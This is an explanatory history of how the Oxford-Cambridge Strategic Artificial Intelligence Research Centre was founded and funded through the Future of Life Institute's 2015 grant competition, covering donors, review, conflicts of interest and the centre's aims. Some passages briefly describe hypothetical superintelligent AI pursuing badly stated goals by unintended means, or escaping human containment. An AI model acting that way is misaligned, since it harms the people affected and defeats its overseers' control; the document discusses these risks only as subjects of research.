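# The founding of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and its Future of Life Institute grant, 2015–16

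## The two institutes and Musk's $10 million pledge

The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) was a joint centre of the universities of Oxford and Cambridge to study how governments, companies and researchers should prepare for very capable artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in the Boston area, awarded a grant of about £1 million for the centre on 1 July 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla Motors and SpaceX, and from the Open Philanthropy Project, a US funder.

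The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge formed the centre. By 2015 they already shared a subject and a manager, and had some experience of applying for funding together.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded FHI in 2005 as a small group of researchers from several disciplines. One of its main subjects was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. Its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the writer Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI received a small part of it, enough to employ a few people for three years. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity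 Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early period.

FHI at first worked mainly on subjects other than AI. From 2006 to 2008 its largest project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, and at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes AI was one topic among several. FHI's focus shifted because of a book Bostrom began in 2009. He started writing about existential risk in general, found that the chapter on AI needed far more space than he had planned, and ended up writing only about AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI and circulated an early manuscript of the book there. It then hired two researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, to work on technical AI safety, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want.

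The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It is about AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, and its main concern is how to control such a machine. A machine that can improve itself might become very powerful and might pursue a badly stated goal literally. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* gives one of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine told to make people happy could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", which means achieving a stated aim by means that nobody intended. It therefore matters whether people learn to control such a machine before they build it. Bostrom opens with a fable about this, which Ough (2025) retells in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Some sparrows go looking for an owl's egg, hoping that a grown owl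 will help them build nests, and ignore the one sparrow who wants to learn how to tame owls first.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and both Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. FHI's funding had been modest until then, but Sandberg writes that it rose substantially after the book's success.

| Source of income | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (James Martin's foundation at Oxford), first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1.3 million |
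| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–14 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–16 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |

These four lines add up to about £4.2 million over roughly ten years, a little of which arrived after 2014. (One donor also gave £225,000 alongside the second Martin School grant, which may be included in the last line.) The £1 million grant was therefore equal to about a quarter of what these sources gave FHI in its first decade, although Oxford had to share it with Cambridge. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put FHI's budget at about $1 million a year, so the full grant, about $1.5 million at the time, would have covered about eighteen months of spending.

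Of the three large grants in the table, only Amlin's was still running in 2015, and it had little to do with AI. It paid for a study of whether insurers endanger their whole industry by relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". FHI thus had a growing staff and a famous book about AI, the subject it was known for, but no grant of comparable size for AI research.

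### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was younger and started with even less money. It began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found Skype, according to the centre's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021). Tallinn told Price that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price, who held a chair at Cambridge, introduced him to Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had written about catastrophic risk in *Our Final Century* (2003). When the University of Cambridge presented their plan in November 2012, the three founders were concerned about a wide range of technological dangers, from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change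 and AI.

The founders had announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post by FHI's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Price then approached FHI about raising money together. In January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The application passed two rounds of selection, but it does not appear among the grants that Ó hÉigeartaigh later listed as current. Meanwhile, Tallinn gave seed money, part of which paid FHI for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time so that he could get CSER started. CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge, hosted it.

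Ó hÉigeartaigh had trained as a geneticist and came to Oxford in 2011 to manage a research programme. His *Curriculum Vitae* describes a role equivalent to deputy director, in which he increased FHI's full-time staff from 5 to 16 and more than doubled its annual budget. He became executive director of CSER in Cambridge in October 2014 and kept his Oxford post until April 2015. Sandberg remembers him as "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus". He held both posts during the conference, the pledge and the opening of FLI's competition.

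### Why money was scarce

Both institutes depended on a few rich individuals because ordinary research funders had little reason to support them. Sandberg writes that such funders prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Price also saw a social obstacle. The subject sounded like science fiction, so academics did not treat it as serious research, and the risk went unexamined whether or not it was real. In 2021, Tallinn said the field had lacked money, talent and reputation in 2011, and he thought academics needed all three before they would take a chance on such topics.

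Each of these shortages made the others worse. Sandberg quotes a comment from inside FHI that without unrestricted gifts the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant research, and that the scattered results might then discourage private donors. The enhancement project and the Amlin study are both examples of FHI taking paid work some distance from the questions it cared about most.

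AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that in 2014 nearly all AI safety work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, which spent $1.75 million between them. The estimate covers only organisations that set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and leaves out mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software. Some of that work might have proved relevant, so the estimate is a better measure of the size of a community than of all useful research.

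### From Puerto Rico to the pledge

FLI was the newest of the three organisations. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, Tallinn founded FLI in 2014 with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and with Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers did all of its work. Its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for the conference, and CSER helped to organise it.

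The organisers wanted people who built AI to talk to people who worried about it, so they kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs and the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, and on law and ethics. The remaining session, on the afternoon of 4 January, was on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to design better machines could very quickly surpass human ability. Its speakers included Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. At least six FHI researchers attended the conference, as did Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh from CSER.

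Open Philanthropy staff also attended. They judged that the meeting drew prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety, and that many left taking it more seriously. Open Philanthropy wrote this to justify a later grant to FLI, so its judgment is not neutral, but the list of people who signed the letter that followed suggests the same.

That letter came out within a week of the conference, with a longer document on research priorities attached. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They included the president of the main US association for AI, a research director at Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owned. Bostrom, Musk and CSER's three founders also signed. A week later the count had passed 4,000,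 according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons.

The text, which FLI published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories write that AI researchers have concentrated on techniques that are neutral as to purpose, and should now also work on making systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They ask for contributions from economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. They do not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Someone concerned only about self-driving cars could sign in good conscience, which probably helps explain how FLI gathered so many mainstream names so fast.

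Timing also helped. Writing that month in CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to rapid gains in image and speech recognition after years of slow progress. These gains made effects on society that had seemed remote look pressing. He still thought human-level AI was decades or possibly centuries away, and saw that as time researchers needed.

On 15 January 2015, four days after CSER reported the letter, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. He gave the letter as his reason, saying that he agreed with the leading AI researchers who said AI safety was important: "I'm today committing $10M to support research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity." *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) carried the statement the same day. *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (Centre for the Study of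 Existential Risk, 2015) added that FLI planned to spend more than half the money on technical AI research and the rest on related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Neither article mentioned a new research centre. Oxford and Cambridge went on to propose a centre for strategy and policy, which would naturally fall within the smaller share.

The pledge was nearly six times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2014, although FLI was to pay it out over several years and Musk attached conditions. Earlier private donors, including Martin and Tallinn, had supported particular institutes, but Open Philanthropy considered FLI's grants the first explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into the field.

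FHI and CSER already had ties to the people behind the money. Musk was an adviser to CSER and had praised Bostrom's book, and Tallinn had helped to found both CSER and FLI. But the pledge reserved no share for either institute. FLI opened the programme to applicants anywhere in the world and soon issued a public call for proposals, so Oxford and Cambridge had to compete with other applicants.

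## How the 2015 grant competition chose its winners

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk announced his pledge. Open Philanthropy described it as the first formal call for proposals in AI safety. By 1 July FLI had considered nearly 300 applicants and picked 37. Expert reviewers judged applications against written criteria, much as they would at a public science agency. But FLI's volunteers ran the process, and the field was so small that organisers, funders and applicants often knew one another.

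### The call

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for work lasting up to three years. Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a single project, and a separate category invited bids for a research centre on AI policy.

The first of two tests for applications was whether the work was "topical". FLI would pay only for research on making AI more robust or beneficial, not on the usual aim of making it more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Research on nearer-term problems could also qualify if it was likely to be a first step towards solving the later ones. FLI was blunter here than in that month's open letter, writing that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

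The second test was whether the work was "impactful", which FLI defined by how much good reviewers expected each dollar to do. They were to weigh the quality of the idea, the applicant's qualifications, the chance of opening a new line of research and the likely effect on the public, among other things. A project likely to fail could still win if its success would matter enough. FLI also capped overheads, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%.

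The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to fund research that nobody else would, and expected good candidates for its grants to be, in general, poor candidates for funding from the US National Science Foundation or a company's research budget. Applicants had an obvious temptation to relabel ordinary AI research as safety research. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI called this "fishing for money" and promised to reject such proposals, or to stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

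FLI expected to spend about 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. It said the final shares would depend on the number and quality of applications.

### From nearly 300 applicants to 37 winners

Applicants had less than six weeks, until 1 March, to send a short proposal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015). A project proposal needed a summary of 300 to 500 words, an outline budget and a CV. Applicants did not need a degree or earlier publications, and at this stage they did not need a link to an institution.

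A review panel screened the short proposals, and FLI planned to invite the best applicants around 21 March to submit full proposals by 17 May. A full proposal for a project could run to 15 pages, with a detailed budget and a list of the team's other funding. FLI would accept only one from any investigator or "closely associated group". It gave project applicants little feedback on their first drafts but expected to give substantial feedback to applicants proposing a centre, so they had a better chance to improve their bids. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals confidentially. In late June a panel met to rank them and set the budgets, and FLI announced the results on 1 July.

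Applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI put its awards at $7.1 million, about 7% of the amount requested. About one applicant in eight succeeded.

FLI responded to the shortage by emailing finalists and urging them to do whatever they could to cut their budgets. In the email, which GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces, FLI told them that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. It argued that low overheads would make the money go further than a federal grant of the same size.

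The awards followed that advice. Of the 32 project grants, ten were for less than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range, and the median was about $130,000. The largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom's centre received $1.5 million and was the only winner at the top of its advertised range. Its grant made up about 22% of the money in the listed awards, slightly more than FLI had expected to spend on all policy work. Four grants for conferences and education made up about 7%, less than half the planned share.

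The other winners worked on very different problems, as the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* make clear:

- Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulse and bad planning, so that a machine would not mistake a person's errors for preferences.
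- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 for AI that notices when it is in a situation its designers did not foresee. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions and only then look for the most useful one, and would turn to people for help.
- Seth Baum received $100,000 to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and to estimate the probability of each. He planned to use fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how smaller events combine into an accident, and to calculate how much a government safety rule, for example, would help.
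- Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should require.

Baum's project and Bostrom's centre both dealt directly with AI far more advanced than any that existed in 2015. Dietterich's project could be relevant to self-driving cars as well as to a superintelligence, and Roff's concerned weapons that governments were already discussing. This mix reflects the call for proposals, which gave priority to long-term problems but accepted work on nearer ones as a step towards solving them.

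### The conditions on the money

Reports of the competition mention $7 million, $10 million and $11 million. The three figures are consistent, but they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's whole pledge |
| $6 million | The most that FLI could draw from the pledge for this round |
| $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's addition to this round |
| About $7 million | This round, with both funders' money |
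| About $4 million | The rest of Musk's pledge, which FLI kept for later grants |
| About $11 million | Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's addition |

FLI used the $11 million figure in the headline of its announcement, although it awarded only about $7 million that day. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help* correctly attributed the $7 million to both funders, but also described it as part of Musk's $10 million. The 37 amounts that FLI listed add up to $6.7 million, about $0.4 million less than the $7.1 million total it later gave. Budget changes after the announcement might explain the difference.

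FLI also had to spread Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, a condition more awkward than the cap. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, so FLI could use the full $6 million only if every project ran for three years. If it spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects, the commitments for the second and third years would fall to $1.5 million each, and $1 million would go unused.

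Open Philanthropy's grant helped with both problems. Howie Lempel, who handled its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now heads the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. This money could pay for shorter projects. Lempel also persuaded applicants to stretch one- or two-year budgets over three years. Open Philanthropy later thought this had saved some value in about ten projects.

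The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the winners from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on a donor's or adviser's recommendation. FLI recommended the grants and followed the research, while the foundation dealt with the universities' finance offices.

Winners of multi-year awards received them as a series of one-year grants. Under FLI's rules, a committee would read each annual report and could then end, cut, maintain or increase the funding. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan research and hiring, and to get their universities to approve their plans. The problem would be worse for anyone founding a centre, who has to offer long-term jobs.

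It is unclear how much of the $10 million Musk eventually paid. The Future of Life Institute reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on AI research grants. Its *2016 Annual Report* lists $2.6 million for the following year, 84% of it for such grants. Together, the grants come to about $4.8 million over two years. Musk and Open Philanthropy were the round's only funders, so at least about $3.6 million must have come from Musk by the end of 2016, which is consistent with two payments of $2 million.

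After that the evidence is indirect. FLI's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes, show donations of $10.4 million from 2015 to 2018 but do not separate Musk's gifts from anyone else's. The filings probably leave out some of the grant money, since the one for 2015 shows expenses of $1.7 million, compared with the $2.9 million in FLI's annual report. The community foundation may have paid the difference directly.

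Donations from Musk's own charity, the Musk Foundation, are also hard to trace. Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk’s foundation has donated money to since 2002*, found in its filings that 86% of its reported giving had gone to three recipients. FLI was not among them, but two were donor-advised funds, which can pass money on without naming the donor. Fortune (2022) reported that the foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021. That matches the sum FLI had held back for later rounds, but Fortune did not link the gift to the 2015 pledge, and the match may be a coincidence. FLI's *Finances*, which covers spending up to 2025, describes Musk's contribution as "seed funding" for the grant programme and gives no amount. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's.

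### Ties between organisers and applicants

Daniel Dewey of FHI helped FLI run the competition that Bostrom, the head of FHI, won. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dewey was one of its main contacts at FLI and a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about the grant. Beckstead had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there.

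Five applicants had worked for FHI or held associate posts there. Two more proposals came from MIRI, whose director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Another two came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and in 2015 it included many of the people worried about AI.

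Open Philanthropy's list covers its own staff's connections, not FLI's. It omits Tallinn's and Musk's links with CSER, which was to run half of the centre. Tallinn was still a director of FLI in 2015, according to FLI's tax filings. FLI also had a scientific advisory board. In its annual report, FLI names the economist Erik Brynjolfsson as a member and calls the physicist Stephen Hawking an adviser, but it does not list every member, so it is unclear from the report whether Bostrom or any other winner was on the board. In the same report, FLI refers to Russell, who won the largest project grant, as "FLI's Stuart Russell".

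None of this proves favouritism. The field had few specialists, and excluding everyone who knew the organisers would have excluded much of the existing expertise. The most important safeguard was outside review. FLI said its first-round reviewers were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, and it counted 16 reviewers in all. It kept the outside reviewers' names secret, which is normal and lets them be frank, but outsiders therefore cannot check how independent they were. Neither the call nor the published answers to applicants' questions contain a rule on conflicts of interest, though FLI has since adopted one for its directors.

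Amodei's place on the review panel gave the process a second check from someone who answered to a different organisation. He argued for 11 of the short proposals, and ten went forward. Open Philanthropy believed that these ten would not have advanced without his support. Four of the ten eventually won grants and the panel rejected at least four, so it evidently did not defer to him. But Amodei advised one of the funders, which also paid one of the applicants as an adviser, so his presence did not make the panel independent of everyone with a stake in the results.

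### Open Philanthropy's two assessments

Open Philanthropy first wrote about the competition in August 2015, a month after the awards. It thought the panel was strong and had made good decisions, and it saw no undue preference for either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. Its view on preference matters given the ties, although Open Philanthropy had sat in on the decisions.

Open Philanthropy's criticisms were mostly about haste. It wanted more planning, a longer schedule and more advice from people who had run such competitions in AI. Some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible, or whether they should negotiate with their universities over the 15% cap. Several considered withdrawing because a small grant no longer seemed worth a long application. The ones Open Philanthropy spoke to stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped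 out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure was one reason, and that this might help explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances in AI.

Open Philanthropy also found that FLI had an incentive to oversell the applications while it was asking for money. Before the second round, FLI estimated how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. It still thought the applications were strong overall. When it gave FLI another $100,000 in March 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that the call for proposals had produced an unexpectedly high number of strong applications.

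The second assessment, made after the projects had run for a year and a half, was less favourable. By then Dewey had joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risk. He and Lempel, who had both worked on the competition, supplied most of the judgments. If that involvement biased them, it probably made them more generous.

They cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The paper count needs some care because FLI's list of that year's publications, which has about forty entries, includes a technical report and a working paper as well as work from major conferences. One of the better-known entries, from Russell's grant, describes how a machine that does not know a person's goal can learn it by working with that person. The counts show that the money produced activity, but not how much of it would have happened without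 the grants.

Dewey and Lempel also tried to answer that question. Open Philanthropy reported that four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that it might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the competition. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and six of these had gone fairly well. It was surprised that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. It had also grown more worried that some researchers used the language of safety for work they would have done anyway, which FLI had tried to prevent.

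Open Philanthropy was least enthusiastic about the six grants for policy and strategy projects, the part of the programme closest to the Oxford-Cambridge centre's work. It thought it unlikely that it would have wanted to fund these projects directly, and somewhat likely that at least some would have gone ahead without the competition. It had reviewed them only briefly, however, and had low confidence in its view. Eight grants went to people or organisations within the effective altruism community, who Open Philanthropy thought would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.

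Open Philanthropy named no projects in either judgment, because it did not want to damage anyone's reputation based on rough impressions. Bostrom's centre was a policy and strategy project, so it was probably one of the six. If so, the competition's largest award went to work that Open Philanthropy, one of its two funders, would probably not have supported directly.

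## The $1.5 million proposal and the centre's stated aims

Bostrom's award was a center grant, the category FLI had reserved for founding a research centre on AI policy, including forecasting. His team proposed a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre that would develop policies for AI more capable than people. But when Oxford announced the award, it said the grant would pay for both policy and technical research.

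### What FLI wanted from a centre

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals offered about $500,000 to $1.5 million for a centre that would organise, direct and pay for research at one or more institutions. The centre could pass money to its partners as sub-grants. FLI discouraged these in the smaller project grants but called them "perfectly acceptable" for centres, which suited a bid from two universities. Applicants had to name a lead investigator at each institution and could describe their research in 20 pages instead of 15.

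FLI wanted the centre to address at least three questions, which together amount to a method for choosing a policy:

1. **Which policies are worth studying?** FLI suggested sorting them by level (global, national or within an organisation), by strictness (binding regulations or industry guidelines) and by whether they apply to software, hardware, projects or individual people.
2. **How should researchers judge a policy?** FLI's suggested criteria included whether anyone could check and enforce compliance, how far the policy would reduce risk, whether it would avoid stifling useful technology, whether people would adopt it, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed.
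3. **Which policies do best by these criteria?** FLI expected this question to take up most of the work, since it called for detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy.

The criteria can conflict. A treaty letting inspectors examine every country's largest computers might reduce risk more than a voluntary code for programmers, but governments would be much less willing to adopt it. The forecasts would be even harder. The progress of AI is already difficult to predict, and FLI wanted a separate prediction for each policy, because a rule can change what companies build and where.

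### What Oxford and Cambridge proposed

The full application does not appear to be public. The Future of Life Institute released a 190-word summary, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Applicants also had to write a technical abstract. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes one sentence from the abstract that also appears in the summary, so the two texts overlapped and may have been identical.

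In the summary, Bostrom's team promised to develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to enact, to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits. They would concentrate on the long term, when AI systems come to exceed human abilities "in most domains of interest". They also undertook to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies before anyone had created the technology. They could not try out these policies on systems that did not exist. They could have used historical comparisons, mathematical models or simulation exercises, but they named no method. They also did not list what they would produce each year, although FLI had encouraged applicants to do so.

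| FLI's question | What the summary offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies are worth studying? | Policies for governments, industry leaders and others | How strict they might be, and what they would apply to |
| How should researchers judge a policy? | Less risk and more benefit | Enforcement, checking, adoption and adaptation |
| Which policies do best? | A promise to formulate, analyse and test policies | Forecasting, or any way of comparing policies |

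In the summary, the team partly answers the first two questions but only promises work on the third, which FLI cared about most. But FLI had asked for no more than 200 words for a lay reader, so the team may have covered all three in the longer description.

*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a page published by FLI, gives some idea of what that description contained. It lists several topics "identified in the grant application", including race dynamics (how competition might tempt developers to neglect safety), failure modes, responsible development, and forecasts of points where someone could usefully intervene. Another topic was whether power would end up with a single decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a "singleton", or remain divided among several. Kumar names further "core SAIRC research areas" when describing a paper that compares AI with the atomic bomb. These include information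 hazards (true information that does harm when it spreads) and legal precedents for controlling dangerous technologies.

The application did cover forecasting, but most of these topics concern the conditions in which a policy would have to work rather than the policies themselves. This is closer to AI strategy, the wider study of how to prepare for very capable AI. Studying these conditions first makes sense, because nobody can tell whether a safety rule would survive a race between countries without understanding the race. It also meant that the policy comparison that FLI wanted would have to wait.

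### The argument for starting early

Bostrom's team used about a third of the summary to explain why this work could not wait. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unregulated development of AI could be very dangerous, both because of "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments and because the technology itself would have unprecedented capability.
2. With earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, policy often came after the technology, and this gave rise to catastrophic risks.
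3. Safety strategies for superintelligence may take decades to implement.
4. Therefore people must develop these strategies before broadly superhuman AI becomes feasible.

The first premise requires only that superintelligence is possible and would not be safe by default. Bostrom had defended both points at length in his book. Critics could reject either point, but they would need to be confident, since the team claimed only that there "could" be significant dangers. A more practical difficulty is that the two dangers may call for different policies. For example, secrecy could keep a dangerous design from an irresponsible government but also prevent outside experts from finding its faults.

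The nuclear example shows that policy came late, but not that earlier policy would have made a difference, which the argument also assumes. The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during a world war because its government wanted them, so a careful study of nuclear policy in the 1930s might have changed little.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, gave a better reason in its 2015 annual report. He wrote that people learned to use fire safely mainly by making mistakes, but that planning ahead is the better strategy for nuclear weapons and future strong AI. On this view, the historical pattern matters less than whether people could recover from the first serious mistake. If smaller accidents came first and governments responded to them, learning from mistakes might still work to some extent. FHI's Andrew Snyder-Beattie later drafted a paper on such "warning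 shots".

The third premise depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose researchers need 10 years to develop a strategy and governments need another 30 to implement it. If superintelligence is 40 years away, the research has to start now. If it is 100 years away, the research can wait 60 years, and if it is 25 years away, there is already too little time. Ó hÉigeartaigh's estimate of decades or possibly centuries, even for human-level AI, is consistent with all three. The case for starting now therefore rests on the chance that the shorter estimates are right, and on the view that being too late would be much worse than being too early.

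The same arithmetic shows a slip in the conclusion. A strategy that takes decades to implement would have to be ready decades before superintelligence becomes feasible, so developing it just before then would be too late.

The team's argument also depends on the unstated premise that people can do useful work on the problem so far in advance. This premise is the easiest part to challenge, and some of the doubts came from people close to the project. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Oxford counted among FHI's own winners, received $119,670 in the same competition to study how to divide effort between near and distant problems. In his summary, included in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he expected superintelligent systems to have different designs from those of 2015, and he thought people were better at answering questions close at hand. He added that future researchers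 could also take up the long-term problems, whereas work on near-term ones "has to happen now if it is to happen at all".

Cotton-Barratt suggested that direct work on safety makes more sense if human-level AI will arrive soon, and that theory and building capability matter more if it is far off. By that reasoning, a centre that trained researchers could be a good investment even if none of its early policies proved useful.

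Open Philanthropy described related doubts when it explained its grant on GiveWell's website. It thought it was too early to be confident about which research would matter once AI became dangerous. It also saw some risk that more attention to the subject would lead to counterproductive regulation, but it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance.

Giulio Prisco, a friend of Bostrom and Sandberg, doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence. Sandberg (2015), in *Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University £1 million grant for AI*, quotes a message Prisco sent to a mailing list in the week of the award. Prisco was glad that FHI had the money, but he compared people to beetles, which could not keep a human locked in a room because they are not clever enough to have locks. If he was right, rules for an existing superintelligence would be futile. But Bostrom's team were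 proposing policies for governments and companies, which could still decide whether and how to build one.

The argument is therefore quite a strong case for having some people study the problem early, but a weaker one for writing regulations early, because good regulations depend on details of the technology that nobody knew in 2015.

### The size of the award

Bostrom's was the only center grant. FLI did not announce how many groups applied for one, so it is unclear how much competition he faced. The award was more than four times the largest project grant and more than eleven times the median one.

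The centre's grant was 22% of the total value of the listed awards, about 21% of all the money that Musk and Open Philanthropy made available, and 23% of the $6.5 million that FLI now gives as the total. Over the maximum of three years, it came to $500,000 a year, shared between two universities.

The £1 million in British announcements is the same grant converted to pounds. The exchange rate is roughly the one Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) used for another grant in December 2015, in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*.

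Sandberg gives a third figure in FHI's final report, writing that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round. He does not itemise it, but it is close to the total of three awards. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports two grants to FHI besides the centre's, to Cotton-Barratt and to Owain Evans. With Evans's $227,212, the three awards total $1.85 million. If Sandberg reached his figure this way, it overstates FHI's own income, because part of the centre's $1.5 million was for Cambridge.

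### How the name and the aims changed

Bostrom's team applied as the "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy". The name no longer included "Policy" when FLI published its list of winners in July 2015. In December Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of the "Strategic AI Research Centre", and job advertisements on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, with a January 2016 deadline, used the full form, "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre". In 2024 the address of FHI's web page about the centre still included "strategic-centre-for-artificial-intelligence-policy".

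The aims broadened at about the same time. On 1 July 2015 FLI described the project as a centre "for studying AI-relevant policy". In its announcement that day, the University of Oxford said the grant was for "policy and technical research", and Bostrom spoke of bringing computer scientists and mathematicians together with philosophers and policy analysts. CSER repeated Oxford's wording two weeks later. FLI's call had allowed this, stating that a centre's questions need not be limited to the three it listed.

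A later description treats technical work as an equal part of the centre, listing two main lines of research, "technical" and "strategic". The description survives in the business directory femtech.health, under *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre*, but FHI probably wrote it, because it refers to "our recent paper with DeepMind". The technical line was about building AI systems that remain safe even when they are highly capable. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere released in June 2016, so the description was written at least a year after the proposal. The directory's copy does not explain the strategic line.

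There were good reasons to combine policy work with technical research. A government cannot sensibly require a safety measure that nobody knows how to build, and FHI had employed technical researchers since 2011. According to a Future of Humanity Institute (2016) update, FHI's May 2016 workshop with MIRI covered AI policy and geopolitical strategy as well as many technical problems of control. Kumar's page also lists technical work among the project's results, including a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

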